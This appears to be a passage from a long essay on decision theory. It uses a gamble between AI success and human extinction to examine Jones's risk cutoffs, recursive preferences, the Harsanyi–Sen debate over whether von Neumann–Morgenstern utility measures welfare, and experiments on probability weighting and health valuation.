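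People may also be more averse to everyone dying together than to an equal risk of dying separately. Growiec and Prettner cite an evolutionary argument for this, since a population can replace individuals who die but can't recover from extinction. Jones's planner treats a 10% chance of extinction as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population, and he acknowledges that many people would find extinction worse. If they do, their cutoffs should be lower than his. This aversion is separate from how quickly the benefits of consumption diminish, so no value of γ can represent it.

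Growiec and Prettner also say that it is unclear how differences in people's curvature would aggregate. The few earlier studies they know of used the same family of utility functions, and they call the area "uncharted territory". Jones's later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025), doesn't fill this gap, because it sets the curvature to 2 in all ten million of its simulations. The simulations use random values for the extinction risk, the effectiveness of safety spending, the value of life and the time until the danger passes. On average, the best policy is to spend 8% of GDP on reducing the risk.

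### The different jobs of γ

These models have only one γ, which matters because in Jones's second model it governs three different comparisons. A planner who adds up utilities uses γ to decide how much less an extra dollar is worth to a rich person than to a poor one. The planner also uses it to compare years, so if people in the future will be richer, a higher γ makes their extra consumption count for less. Finally, the planner averages utility over uncertain outcomes, so γ determines how much consumption people would give up to avoid a gamble over how much they consume.

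Economists call the second of these intertemporal substitution. A person with a high γ wants smooth consumption and will accept less this year only in return for much more next year. The elasticity of intertemporal substitution, which measures how readily someone makes such trades, is 1/γ in these models. People who dislike uneven consumption over time need not dislike risk to the same degree. Growiec and Prettner note that their model assumes γ also governs humanity's willingness to risk extinction.

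Jones calls γ the coefficient of risk aversion, but he explains the low cutoffs by diminishing returns. In his 2025 slides he says people don't need a fourth flat-screen TV and would rather have more years to enjoy what they already have. A planner with γ = 2 who reasons this way resembles the skeptic in the second story, who was risk-neutral about welfare but thought AI success would add little to the status quo. If u measures welfare, the planner maximizes expected total welfare and is not averse to risk in welfare.

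We can add aversion to risk in welfare by applying a second function, φ, to total discounted utility and ranking gambles by the expected value of the result. Suppose φ is the square root and extinction still counts as zero. In Jones's model with 10% growth, the cutoff then falls from 4.9% to 2.5% for γ = 2, and from 36% to 20% for log utility. If φ instead raises the total to the power 0.11, the log planner's cutoff falls to 4.9%, the same as for a planner with γ = 2 and no φ. The log planner thinks AI success would add 57% to the value of the future and the other planner thinks it would add 5%, but they accept the same risk because the log planner is also averse to risk in welfare. A low cutoff is therefore no evidence that γ is 2. If we had independent evidence that welfare rises with the logarithm of consumption, we would have to explain the rest of the caution in some other way.

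### Separating risk aversion from substitution over time

Economists have had a standard way to pull two of these jobs apart since 1989, when Larry Epstein and Stanley Zin, and separately Philippe Weil, developed what they call recursive preferences. Instead of adding up utilities over the years, a person works backwards in two steps. First she replaces her uncertain future with a certain one that she finds equally good, using a coefficient of risk aversion. Then she combines this with her present consumption, using a separate elasticity of substitution. If V is the value of the future in units of consumption, the first step gives

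(E[V^(1−γ)])^(1/(1−γ))

where E is the expected value. Here γ measures only risk aversion.

This approach is common in work on climate change and financial disasters. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) argues that tying the two parameters together is least attractive in climate policy. Carbon emissions may lead to futures with very low consumption. With recursive preferences, a person's aversion to those futures can raise the estimated cost of emissions without changing how she trades off the present against the future.

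*Uniqueness of Recursive Utility with Unbounded Consumption and Non-Expected Utility* (2026) applies the same preferences to an economy with rare disasters, with a risk aversion of 3.78. It also shows that the method may not give a unique value. Today's value depends on tomorrow's, which depends on the next day's, so finding it means solving an equation that may have more than one solution. If the elasticity of substitution is exactly 1, the equation for this economy has two solutions even within a restricted class of functions. Otherwise, it has only one in that class.

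Growiec and Prettner suggest recursive preferences as a way to improve their model, but leave this for future work. Changing the formula would not be enough, because extinction, unlike the financial and climate disasters in these other models, leaves no one to consume anything. If we treat extinction as zero consumption and γ is above 1, the first step gives a value of zero whenever extinction has any chance of happening, so the person would refuse every catastrophe gamble. Her preferences would violate continuity, like those of someone with a cutoff of zero.

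To avoid this, the model needs a positive level of consumption, k, such that living at that level forever would be exactly as bad as extinction. Suppose that γ = 2, that consumption stays at 1 in the status quo and that success raises it to 55 for good. Consumption is then constant in each outcome, so the elasticity of substitution makes no difference. The cutoff depends on k:

| k, as a share of today's consumption | Personal cutoff |
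| --- | --- |
| 1/7 | 14% |
| 1/10 | 9.8% |
| 1/100 | 1.0% |
| 0 | 0% |

The first row matches Jones's function for γ = 2, which makes life at a seventh of today's consumption exactly as good as death. He gets this level by assuming that a year of life is worth six years of consumption. Someone with the same γ who thought that even a very poor life was much better than extinction would have a far lower cutoff. So the cutoff still reflects both a person's attitude to risk and how bad she thinks extinction would be, even when risk aversion is separated from substitution over time.

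## The dispute over whether von Neumann–Morgenstern utility measures welfare

Harsanyi thought that the risks people take for something show how much it matters to them, so their vNM utilities already measure their welfare. He therefore rejected the assumption, which we have often made, that a sum of vNM utilities can differ from a sum of welfare. If he was right, the skeptic's 0.98 measures welfare, and attitude to risk makes no separate contribution to it.

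In the first story about the skeptic, she is averse to risk in welfare, and in the second, she is neutral to it but has little to gain from AI success. Anyone who thinks that either story could be true has to accept that vNM utility doesn't always measure welfare. On Harsanyi's view, the first story is a misleading description of the person in the second.

Harsanyi's total is a sum of welfare only if two claims are true. The first is that, within one life, differences in vNM utility are proportional to differences in welfare, so a change that adds twice as much utility is twice as big an improvement. The second is that one unit of utility represents the same amount of welfare for everyone. Greaves (2017), in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, distinguishes these claims and accepts that Harsanyi didn't establish the second. Most of the dispute is about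 the first.

### Sen's objection and Harsanyi's reply

Sen objected in 1976 and 1977 that Harsanyi's theorem concerns one way of assigning numbers, which need not measure welfare. He called vNM utilities "V-values" and agreed that they are important for predicting choices under uncertainty and that, given Harsanyi's assumptions, the V-value of social welfare is a linear combination of people's V-values. But someone who claims that social welfare is not a simple sum of individual welfare may have another measure of welfare in mind, and the theorem doesn't refute that claim.

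In a passage that Greaves quotes, Harsanyi replied that Sen wanted people to act as utilitarians but hide it, and dismissed this as a "cumbersome camouflage operation". People would choose whatever maximizes a weighted sum of vNM utilities and represent each person's interests by that person's vNM utility, but refuse to call that utility welfare.

The charge is fair against someone who already accepts the sum as a guide to policy, since renaming the numbers won't change which policy they choose. But many people would accept the sum only because they think it adds up welfare, so the name matters to them. For example, if the first story about the skeptic is true, a classical utilitarian would accept a 40% chance of catastrophe, while a follower of Harsanyi might refuse it.

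Greaves suggests that Harsanyi and Sen talked past each other because they disagreed about what gives a word its meaning. Harsanyi may have been an operationalist, someone who thinks that a quantity means nothing without a procedure for measuring it. Choices between gambles provide such a procedure. Sen was happy to rely on introspection. In an invented dialogue, the character who speaks for Sen admits that nobody could derive his welfare numbers from his behaviour, but adds that he can't derive his opponent's numbers for comparisons between people from behaviour either. This is a good reply to Harsanyi, whose total depends on such comparisons.

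### The same gambles with other numbers

Weymark (1991) formalized the objection in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen debate on utilitarianism*. A person's expected utility ranks gambles in the order they prefer them, but so does any increasing function of it. vNM utility is unique, up to the choice of zero and unit, only among functions whose expected value ranks the gambles in that order.

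We can see this with the skeptic in the first story. For any gamble, there is an amount of welfare that she would find exactly as good if she had it for certain. If the gamble has expected utility U, this amount is

100 · (1 − (1 − U)^(1/5.64))

which is her function φ run backwards. With a 10% chance of catastrophe, U is 0.90 and the gamble is worth a certain welfare of about 34. She has 50 in the status quo, so she turns the gamble down. With a 1% chance, the gamble is worth about 56 and she takes it. We get the same choices by comparing 0.90 and 0.99 with 0.98. The only difference is that a gamble's number is no longer the average of its outcomes' numbers, and nothing in the vNM axioms obliges us to write her preferences in a form that uses averages.

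If we measure people by such numbers, Harsanyi's total stops being a simple sum. With K = 0 and G = 1, and with wₑ and wₛ for the welfare of the enthusiast and the skeptic in the first story, the total for certain outcomes is

wₑ/100 + 1 − (1 − wₛ/100)^5.64.

This is linear in his welfare but curved in hers. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015) give the general case in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*. Society's ranking still depends on a sum with one term per person, but each term can be a curved function of that person's number. They quote Weymark's conclusion that the linearity of Harsanyi's formula has no significance, because it comes from using vNM representations and "the use of such representations is arbitrary".

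Harsanyi's theorem supports different moral theories depending on whether vNM utility measures welfare. Suppose that everyone's vNM utility is the square root of their welfare. Two people with a welfare of 5 each then have a total utility of about 4.5, while one person at 10 and another at 0 have about 3.2. Harsanyi's sum is therefore higher for the equal outcome, although total welfare is 10 in both. This ranking fits prioritarianism, the view that a benefit counts for more when it goes to someone worse off. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk conclude that the theorem links the right attitude to risk in welfare with the right attitude to inequality in welfare, so that risk neutrality leads to utilitarianism and risk aversion to prioritarianism.

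### Alicia and Bogdan

The economist John Roemer gives an example in which vNM utility and welfare differ even though people care only about their welfare. It appears in his chapter of *Justice, Political Liberalism, and Utilitarianism* (2008), edited by Fleurbaey, Salles and Weymark.

Alicia's welfare from a guaranteed amount of cash is the square root of that amount. When she faces a gamble, her welfare is the square root of the average payoff. A coin flip for $100 therefore gives her a welfare of √50, or about 7.1, although her welfare would be 10 with $100 and 0 with nothing, which averages to 5. Roemer suggests that Alicia is usually in low spirits but perks up when she faces a gamble. Because she ranks gambles by her welfare, she also ranks them by their average payoff, so her vNM utility is the amount of cash. Bogdan is just like her, and they agree that a unit of welfare is worth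 the same to either of them.

Suppose we have $100 to divide between them. A utilitarian would split it equally, for a total welfare of about 14.1, against 10 if one person got everything. Harsanyi's impartial observer maximizes a weighted sum of the two amounts. With equal weights she is indifferent between all divisions, and with unequal weights she gives all of it to one person. Roemer rejects the reply that she could choose the weights after seeing what there is to divide, because suitable weights would then justify any efficient division and her formula would have no content. He accuses Harsanyi of "confusing a mathematical sum of vNM utilities with the substantive view of utilitarianism".

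Alicia's excitement complicates the example. If a gamble raises her welfare while she waits for the result, her excitement arguably belongs in the description of the outcome, and cash alone doesn't determine how well off she is. But Roemer's objection doesn't depend on excitement. The skeptic in the first story has the same kind of gap between vNM utility and welfare, even if she doesn't enjoy or dread anything. The objection does require a measure of welfare that doesn't come from gambles, and Roemer's chapter states this as an assumption.

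On Sen, Weymark and Roemer's view, the two stories can therefore describe different people. In the first story, the skeptic's vNM utility overstates the share of her possible welfare that she has in the status quo, and no positive weight on that utility can correct this.

In another chapter of the same volume, Blackorby, Donaldson and Weymark examine whether it helps to start with utilities that can be compared between people. They derive weighted utilitarianism only if gains and losses are comparable between people and every utility function has the expected-value form. They find no good reason in expected utility theory to exclude other functions that rank gambles in the same order.

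### Broome and Bernoulli's hypothesis

The philosopher John Broome has defended the step that Sen found missing. He calls it Bernoulli's hypothesis, after Daniel Bernoulli's proposal to rank gambles by their expected welfare. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk report that Broome himself finds it implausible at first sight, because it implies that a coin flip between a welfare of 0 and a welfare of 100 is as good for anyone as a certain welfare of 50.

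His main reason for accepting it is that we may have no other way to say how large a difference in welfare is. We know that some lives are better than others, but he doubts that we have "a clear intuitive concept of good that is quantitative". Gambles can provide one. He compares them to a pair of scales. If an apple for certain is just as good for someone as a coin flip between a banana and a coconut, that is like a banana and a coconut in one pan balancing two apples in the other. We can then naturally say that the apple's goodness is halfway between theirs.

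On this reading, Bernoulli's hypothesis defines the size of welfare differences. The first story about the skeptic is then contradictory, because it puts the status quo at 50 for someone who finds it as good as a 98% chance of AI success. The second story describes her correctly, so 0.98 is the right number for her.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk offer a different argument, which applies even if welfare differences already have a size. As we saw, Harsanyi's assumptions and impartiality about who has which level of welfare together imply that everyone's vNM utility is the same function of welfare. So there must be one correct attitude to risk in welfare. Neutrality stands out because it is symmetrical, while risk aversion and risk seeking come in endless degrees, and nothing seems to single out one of them. This suggests that neutrality is the correct attitude, but someone who thinks caution is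 correct could accept that the correct degree is vague, or could reject one of the assumptions that lead to a single attitude.

If Bernoulli's hypothesis is a claim about what is good for people, the first story makes sense, but the skeptic in it is mistaken to refuse a gamble with a 10% chance of catastrophe, because the gamble would be better for her than the status quo. A sum of what is good for people would give her status quo a utility of 0.50 instead of 0.98, and the social cutoff would be 50%. So we can accept Bernoulli's hypothesis without accepting that the skeptic's choices measure her welfare.

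### The comparison with measuring length

Broome and the philosopher Mathias Risse have also tried to show that the vNM scale is not an arbitrary choice. Measuring length illustrates the idea. We can learn which of two rods is longer by holding them side by side, but to learn that one is twice as long as the other, we also need a way of combining rods, such as laying them end to end. Similarly, vNM theory not only orders outcomes but also lets us combine two of them by mixing them in a gamble. On this defence, that operation justifies treating differences in vNM utility as meaningful.

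Weymark (2005), in *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, concedes that he and Sen had overlooked this feature of the theory, but denies that it gives a compelling ethical reason to use the vNM scale. Measuring length shows how it could fail to give one. We could label a two-metre rod 100 and a three-metre rod 1,000, and multiply the labels when we join the rods. The joined rod would be labelled 100,000, and these labels would record the same facts as metres do. We prefer metres because adding is more convenient. But convenience is a poor reason for choosing a welfare scale, because the choice can change which outcome has the larger total across people.

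Weymark also finds that another of Broome's proposals uses a strength-of-preference relation in addition to the vNM axioms. With such a relation, we can say how large welfare differences are. But we can then ask whether people's choices between gambles agree with it, the question Sen thought Harsanyi had left open.

### Did "welfare" ever have a definite size?

Greaves defends Harsanyi more radically. She thinks Sen and Weymark's objection is only about words and probably has no definite content.

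Greaves suggests that when the early utilitarians used the word "welfare", they had a reasonably clear idea of which lives were better, but not of how much better. Talk about the size of boxes is similar. We all agree about which of two cubic boxes is bigger, but "twice as big" could mean twice the side length, twice the area of a face or twice the volume, and ordinary usage doesn't settle which. The difference matters if someone asks whether a box that is twice as big needs a doorway twice as wide, because the answer is yes only for side length.

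Greaves's other main example comes from physics. Special relativity has two quantities, rest mass and relativistic mass, that each fit part of what Newtonians believed about "mass". Modern textbooks use "mass" for only one of them. This makes an unclear word more precise and keeps every sentence that was definitely true, so it doesn't change the subject. Greaves thinks that Harsanyi did the same for welfare when he chose the vNM scale, but that he should have said so.

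Greaves tentatively concludes that the word was unclear, rather than already meaning something other than vNM utility, because no candidate meaning is clearly best. The argument appeals to a common theory of meaning, according to which a word refers to whatever best fits the way people use it, with some preference for natural quantities over contrived ones. The vNM scale fits usage well because it comes from judgements about which gambles are better for a person, and so reflects how important each difference is. A scale that counts the distinguishable states of happiness between two experiences fits less well, since there might be a huge number of states between experiences that people consider almost equally good. A measure from brain science might be more natural than the vNM scale, but an arbitrary curved version of the vNM scale would be less natural.

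On Greaves's view, no fact made one story about the skeptic true and the other false before anyone chose a measure. Once we adopt Harsanyi's measure, only the second is true. The skeptic may sincerely say that AI success would improve on the status quo as much as the status quo improves on extinction. Greaves would have to treat this claim as no more definite than "twice as big", at least until we choose a measure.

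This is harder to maintain if people can rank exchanges of one outcome for another, for example by judging that exchanging K for Q is as good as exchanging Q for G. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk trace this method to work by Franz Alt in 1936. They consider it the most general way to measure welfare without gambles, since it assumes nothing substantive about what welfare contains. Other methods assume more. For example, we could ask how many people in a mediocre condition we would have to help to match helping one person in a terrible condition, but this assumes that moral value is a sum of welfare.

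Much of the dispute therefore depends on whether people can rank exchanges without guessing or thinking about gambles. If they can, they already have an idea of how large a welfare difference is, and Harsanyi's measure might conflict with it. Otherwise, Sen has no second quantity to compare with vNM utility.

Roemer's example raises another difficulty for Greaves. She accepts as a platitude that a hundred dollars improves your life more when you are very poor than when you are comfortable, and this is one of her reasons for thinking that welfare is more than an ordering. But every extra dollar adds the same amount to Alicia's vNM utility. If we identify Alicia's welfare with that utility, the platitude is false of her, so Harsanyi's choice would change the meaning of "welfare" and not just make it more precise. Greaves could reasonably reply that people like Alicia are too unusual to affect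 what the word means, but her defence of Harsanyi would then depend on how people actually respond to risk.

### Fleurbaey and Mongin's middle position

Sen complained in 1986 that Harsanyi had "no independent concept of individual utilities" that social welfare could be the sum of. Fleurbaey and Mongin agree that we need such a concept to decide whether Harsanyi's theorem has anything to do with utilitarianism. They supply one, and then argue that vNM utility does measure welfare.

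They imagine a classical utilitarian who has measured everyone's welfare without using gambles and who ranks certain outcomes by total welfare. Their key assumption is that she can extend this ranking to gambles in a way that satisfies the vNM axioms and respects unanimous indifference. By Harsanyi's theorem, her own vNM utility is then a weighted sum of other people's. But when an outcome is certain, her utility depends only on total welfare. For two people with welfare x and y, this means that

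f(x + y) = g(x) + h(y)

where f converts total welfare into her utility, and g and h convert each person's welfare into that person's vNM utility, with the weights included.

Moving one unit of welfare from one person to the other leaves the total unchanged, so the fall in g must equal the rise in h. This is true wherever the two people start, so an extra unit must always add the same amount to g, and the same amount to h. Given that the functions are continuous, both are straight lines with the same slope. Each person's vNM utility therefore measures their welfare. Fleurbaey and Mongin then show that anyone else who satisfies Harsanyi's assumptions must maximize a weighted sum of this welfare, and they call his argument "incomplete, but not flawed".

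The proof requires people's welfare to vary smoothly and separately, so it doesn't apply to K, Q and G on a single planet. It does apply on separate planets with many levels of welfare, where it rules out the first story if the key assumption is true. Fleurbaey and Mongin infer neutrality to risk in welfare from that assumption, but Dyer and Sarin, who proved a similar result, considered such neutrality an extremely strong requirement.

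Someone who believes the first story can deny the assumption. Suppose only the skeptic's planet is at stake. She is indifferent between the status quo and a gamble with a 2% chance of catastrophe, and the enthusiast isn't affected, so everyone is indifferent. Yet the gamble has an expected welfare of 98, against 50 for the status quo. A utilitarian who maximizes expected total welfare would take the gamble, which would violate the Pareto principle. Pivato's proposal to add up the utilities of risk-neutral delegates allows this violation.

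Fleurbaey and Mongin acknowledge that we could reject the vNM axioms or the Pareto principle, and they call the objections to both "weighty". Their theorem therefore shows that a classical utilitarian who believes the first story has to give up one of Harsanyi's assumptions, but it can't refute the story itself. Greaves rejects their method because, if "welfare" has no definite size until we choose one, their independent welfare numbers don't refer to anything.

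### One ranking for everyone

McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2017), in *Utilitarianism with and without expected utility*, use a single ranking of gambles over levels of welfare instead of a separate utility function for each person. Their approach doesn't require welfare differences to have a size. The ranking applies between people as well as within one life, so if the gamble you face ranks higher than the one I face, yours is better for you than mine is for me.

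They make three assumptions about society:

- Only the gamble that each person faces matters, and not how different people's results are connected.
- If everyone is certain to end up equally well off, society ranks gambles in the same way as the single ranking does.
- It makes no difference which person is which, even if two people swap places in only some of the ways a gamble could turn out.

Given these assumptions, the single ranking fully determines society's ranking. If the single ranking satisfies the vNM axioms, society maximizes expected total utility. But the single ranking can also violate the axioms, so McCarthy and colleagues argue that expected utility isn't essential to Harsanyi's approach. Depending on the single ranking, society may follow standard utilitarianism or give absolute priority to the worst off.

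McCarthy and colleagues say they offer no argument against Sen and Weymark about whether any of this should be called utilitarianism. They invite anyone who objects to the term to read it as "Harsanyi-style utilitarianism".

Their approach gives an unusual result for the first story, where catastrophe, the status quo and AI success each leave the skeptic and the enthusiast equally well off. The catastrophe gamble offers both the same chances of the same levels of welfare, so it can't be better than the status quo for one and worse for the other, whatever they prefer. Since everyone is also certain to end up as well off as each other, society has to adopt the cutoff in the single ranking, which is 50% if the enthusiast has the right attitude to risk and 2% if the skeptic does. Neither person's attitude gets its own weight, and averaging the two cutoffs would make no sense.

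In the second story, the status quo is better for the skeptic than for the enthusiast, so the single ranking can treat their prospects differently. If the ranking is risk-neutral and uses that story's welfare numbers, the social cutoff is 26%. The skeptic lowers the cutoff because she has more to lose in the status quo relative to what she could gain, not because of her attitude to risk.

### Why this doesn't settle the skeptic's weight

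Suppose Harsanyi's defenders are right that von Neumann–Morgenstern utility measures welfare within a single life. In welfare, the status quo is then halfway from catastrophe to AI success for the enthusiast and 98% of the way for the skeptic. This removes a reason to distrust the skeptic's 0.98. But we still don't know how the welfare difference between catastrophe and AI success compares between the two people, so we don't know how to weight their utilities, and the social cutoff could be anywhere between 2% and 50%.

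Defenders of Harsanyi largely concede this. Greaves accepts that Harsanyi's theorem supports at most a weighted sum of welfare, and Fleurbaey and Mongin call the possibly unequal weights a weakness from a utilitarian point of view. People even disagree about whether the theorem presupposes comparisons between lives. According to Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, Broome thought that it does, while the philosopher Richard Jeffrey thought that we could derive these comparisons from people's preferences and a social ranking we judge fair. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk reject both views. On Jeffrey's approach, someone who considers a social cutoff of 10% fair could infer that the skeptic's distance is five times the enthusiast's. But they would need some other reason to think 10% is fair, since they derived the comparison from that judgment.

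Comparing lives can't settle the question about a single life either. Suppose we learned that catastrophe is equally bad for the two people and AI success equally good. This would fix the units, but the social cutoff would still depend on how good the status quo is for the skeptic. Harsanyi's defenders would have to say that the skeptic is now almost twice as far above catastrophe as the enthusiast, and their only evidence would be that she accepts less risk. Their critics could say that the two people are now equally well off, but would need evidence about the skeptic's welfare that doesn't come from her choices between gambles.

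## Experiments that compare risky choice with strength of preference

Since the 1950s, researchers have asked people how strong their preferences are for money, jobs and health, without mentioning gambles. They have then compared the answers with the utilities implied by the same people's choices between gambles.

### Asking without gambles

The most direct way to measure strength of preference is to ask someone which of two improvements matters more to her. If going from $0 to $10 matters more than going from $100 to $110, we can raise the $110 until the two steps matter equally, then trace out the rest of her welfare curve by asking for more steps of the same size. We can also check whether her answers are consistent. If she judges the step from A to B equal to the step from D to E, and B to C equal to E to F, she should also judge A to C equal to D to F.

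A rating scale is quicker. The person puts the worst outcome at 0 and the best at 100, then places the others so that the gaps between them reflect how much each improvement matters. But people may avoid the ends of the scale, or spread their answers evenly whatever the outcomes are.

A third method uses trade-offs over time, such as a smaller payment now against a larger one next year, or a shorter life in good health against a longer one in bad health. These are real choices, so economists tend to trust them more than introspection. But we can only derive a welfare curve from them by assuming something about how people value time.

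### How often the two measures agree

Early comparisons mostly found that people's vNM utility curves differ from their strength-of-preference curves. *A New Measure of Attitude Towards Risk* (Fleisher, 1985) collects several. Allais reported both curves for four people from an experiment he ran in 1952, and they differed for all four. When Fischer asked ten people about choosing a job, the vNM utilities of five were not a straight-line function of their strength of preference. Currim and Sarin, also using job choices, found a difference for 30 of 43 people. Keller (1985) compared the curves in 29 cases and found them the same in only three, but aversion to risk in welfare explained just ten of the 29.

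These counts probably exaggerate the disagreement. Both curves come from imprecise answers, so they would often differ a little even if the person were neutral to risk in welfare. The small number of risk-averse cases is more informative, because noise alone doesn't explain why we should expect a cautious person to dislike risk in welfare.

Smidts (1997) found similar results in a field study of 253 farmers, *The relationship between risk attitude and strength of preference*. In two consecutive years, he measured their attitudes to uncertain prices and their strength of preference for different price levels. He clearly rejected a straight-line relationship between the two. An exponential curve fitted better, as Bell and Raiffa's argument for a constant attitude to risk in welfare would predict. But the farmers differed greatly in the direction and degree of that attitude, and most liked risk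 in welfare. If the skeptic were like most of them, the status quo would be worth even more than 98 out of 100 to her, and the second story would be closer to the truth than the first.

Smidts found no significant change in the farmers' attitudes between the two years, but the correlation between the two measurements was low. Individual farmers' results shifted, perhaps because the method is too noisy to measure any one person's attitudes reliably.

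Attitudes to risk can also change from one decision to the next. Fleisher describes a 1983 experiment in which Roman Krzysztofowicz asked six water experts about releases from a reservoir. He measured how strongly they preferred different amounts of water when the supply was certain, then measured their vNM utilities twice, once after a forecast of very low supply and once after a forecast of very high supply. A constant attitude to risk in welfare fitted the answers within each decision, but three of the six experts switched from disliking such risk to liking it, or the reverse, between the two.

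Fleisher suspects that framing caused the switch, since the same amount of water is a gain after a bad forecast and a loss after a good one. If so, this would count against Dyer and Sarin's conjecture that strength of preference could explain why people treat gains and losses differently, while their attitude to risk in welfare stays constant. Six people are too few to settle the matter, but the skeptic's φ might likewise depend on whether she thinks of the status quo as something she already has or as one of three possible futures.

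A deeper problem is that the early studies assumed people maximize expected utility. They attributed any remaining gap between utility measured from gambles and strength of preference to attitude to risk in welfare. Abdellaoui, Barrios and Wakker (2007), in *Reconciling introspective utility with revealed preference*, point out that different ways of measuring utility from gambles gave results that differed from one another about as much as they differed from strength of preference. So the gap might come from how the early studies analysed the gambles.

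### Weighting the probabilities

Earlier we met someone who is indifferent between 25 units of consumption for certain and an even chance of 0 or 100. We gave her a utility of √c and asked how much of its curvature came from welfare. But suppose that her utility is simply c, and that she doesn't take the probabilities at face value. Let r(p) be the weight she gives to a probability p of the better outcome, with r(p) = p². To value the coin flip, she

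1. starts with the worse outcome, which is worth 0;
2. takes the improvement from the worse outcome to the better one, which is 100;
3. multiplies it by the weight of a 50% chance, which is 0.5² = 0.25.

The result is 25, as before. The two explanations agree about every gamble between 0 and some larger amount, but they differ when the worse outcome isn't 0. With a utility of √c and no weighting, a coin flip between 36 and 100 has an average utility of (6 + 10)/2 = 8, so it is worth 64. With a utility of c and squared probabilities, the same flip is worth 36 + 0.25 × (100 − 36) = 52. Further gambles can therefore separate weighting from the curvature of utility, but they can't show how much of the remaining curvature comes from welfare.

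With more than two outcomes, she adds the improvements one at a time, each multiplied by the weight r gives to the chance of getting at least that much. Mogensen (2022), in *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*, attributes this rule to the philosopher Lara Buchak, who calls the result risk-weighted expected utility. Someone whose r gets steeper as p rises, as p² does, gives extra weight to the worst outcomes. Buchak calls such a person risk avoidant.

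The rule also permits choices like those in Allais's example. In Mogensen's version, many people prefer $1 million for certain to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing, but prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. If $1 million has utility 1 and r(p) = p², the rule permits both choices as long as $5 million has a utility between 1.21 and 2.99.

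Prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed to describe how people actually choose, uses a different curve. People typically give small chances too much weight and large chances too little. A one-in-three chance gets about the right weight, but a two-in-three chance gets a weight of only about 0.51.

### Forty-seven students in France

Abdellaoui, Barrios and Wakker tested whether this curve closes the gap. They interviewed 50 economics students and excluded three who gave erratic answers. All the large sums were hypothetical. At the time, 1,000 francs was worth about $170.

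In the first part, each student compared two gambles. One paid 5,000 francs with a probability of one in three and 2,000 otherwise. The other paid some larger prize with the same probability and only 1,000 otherwise. On average, the students found the gambles equally good when the larger prize was 8,048 francs. The experimenters then replaced the 5,000 with each student's own answer and repeated the question, which gave an average of 11,002. They continued in this way for six steps in all. Each step makes up for the same loss of 1,000 francs at the same odds, so all six must add the same utility, however a student weights probabilities.

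The students also judged strength of preference directly. Starting from the first step, they named amounts that would make each further step matter as much to them as the first:

| Step | From gambles (francs) | From strength of preference (francs) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 8,048 | 8,048 |
| 2 | 11,002 | 11,482 |
| 3 | 14,244 | 15,076 |
| 4 | 18,023 | 19,268 |
| 5 | 22,165 | 24,210 |
| 6 | 26,810 | 30,161 |

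None of the differences is statistically significant, but they all go in the same direction, and the last is about 12%. If they are real, welfare flattens slightly faster than utility, so the students on average liked risk in welfare a little, as the farmers did.

A second comparison shows the effect of this weighting. The experimenters asked 34 of the students what certain amount was as good as a gamble with a two-in-three chance of the sixth-step amount and a one-in-three chance of 5,000 francs. The average answer was 13,329 francs. Under expected utility, this amount should be two thirds of the way up the utility scale, but the first method had put that point at around 18,000 francs. If a two-in-three chance counts as 0.51, the answer should be about halfway up the scale, which the first method had put at 14,244 francs. With this correction, Abdellaoui and colleagues found no significant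 difference between any of their measures.

This is the best evidence here that utility can measure welfare once we remove probability weighting, but it has limits. The figure of 0.51 comes from earlier studies, and the analysis applied it to everyone. The results are averages, because the sample was too small to support conclusions about individuals. The first method and the direct judgments may also agree because both make people think about how much one amount improves on another. Abdellaoui and colleagues give this as the psychological explanation of their result, and they added the questions about certain amounts partly to check that the students weren't using the same shortcut twice.

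### Risk compared with time

A later experiment casts doubt on the idea of a single utility. Abdellaoui, Bleichrodt and colleagues (2013), in *Is There One Unifying Concept of Utility?*, compared utility under risk with utility over time for 65 students in Rotterdam and 50 in Paris. In the risk questions, students named a guaranteed amount they considered as good as a gamble. In the time questions, they named an immediate amount they considered as good as one payment now and another in six months or a year. The analysis allowed for probability weighting in the risk questions and for any discount rate in the time questions.

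For gains, utility was curved under risk but close to a straight line over time. Students with more curved utility under risk also didn't tend to have more curved utility over time. The correlation for gains was 0.14 in Rotterdam and −0.04 in Paris, neither significantly different from zero. The Paris students had a one in twenty chance of playing one of the questions about gains for real money, so the mismatch doesn't seem to depend on the stakes being hypothetical.

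This doesn't directly contradict the earlier result, because utility over time isn't the same as strength of preference. Someone who receives €200 in six months doesn't have to spend it that week, so her answers may be weak evidence of how much good another €200 does her at any one time. But it does mean that we can't assume a measure tracks welfare just because it avoids gambles, since two such measures may disagree.

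### The value of a year in poor health

Health economists face this problem in practice. They put death at 0 and full health at 1, value other states of health in between, and add up the values across people and years. The catastrophe gamble uses the same scale, with K = 0 and G = 1.

The standard gamble measures a health state's vNM utility on this scale. If a patient is indifferent between her present state and a treatment with an 85% chance of a cure and a 15% chance of death, her state has a value of 0.85. In the other common method, the time trade-off, she chooses between ten years in her present state and a shorter life in full health. If she finds seven healthy years just as good, the value is 0.70.

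The standard gamble usually gives a higher value than the time trade-off. An obvious explanation is that people dislike risking their lives, so they demand good odds even when their health is poor. Probability weighting would have the same effect. If the patient treats an 85% chance of a cure as though it were 75%, her state is really worth 0.75. The time trade-off can err in the other direction, since it assumes that every year counts equally. If she discounts future years at 5%, the last three of ten years hold only a quarter of the total value, so her answer of seven years also implies 0.75. With these made-up but unremarkable figures, both original values, 0.85 and 0.70, were wrong, and correcting them removes the whole gap.

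A 1999 study by Stalmeier and Bezembinder gives some support to this kind of correction. Abdellaoui, Barrios and Wakker report that the two researchers got similar values for living with migraine from gambles and from strength of preference once they analysed the gambles with prospect theory.

The choice of method affects who gets treated. A year's relief from the patient's condition is worth 0.15 of a healthy year by the standard gamble and 0.30 by the time trade-off. The time trade-off therefore gives cures for the condition twice the priority relative to life-saving treatments. If health services used each patient's own gambles, a cautious patient's cure would count for less than a bold patient's, even if both suffered equally. Using average values from a large group avoids this unfairness, but the group's average attitude to risk still affects those values.

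### A skeptic who overweights a 2% chance

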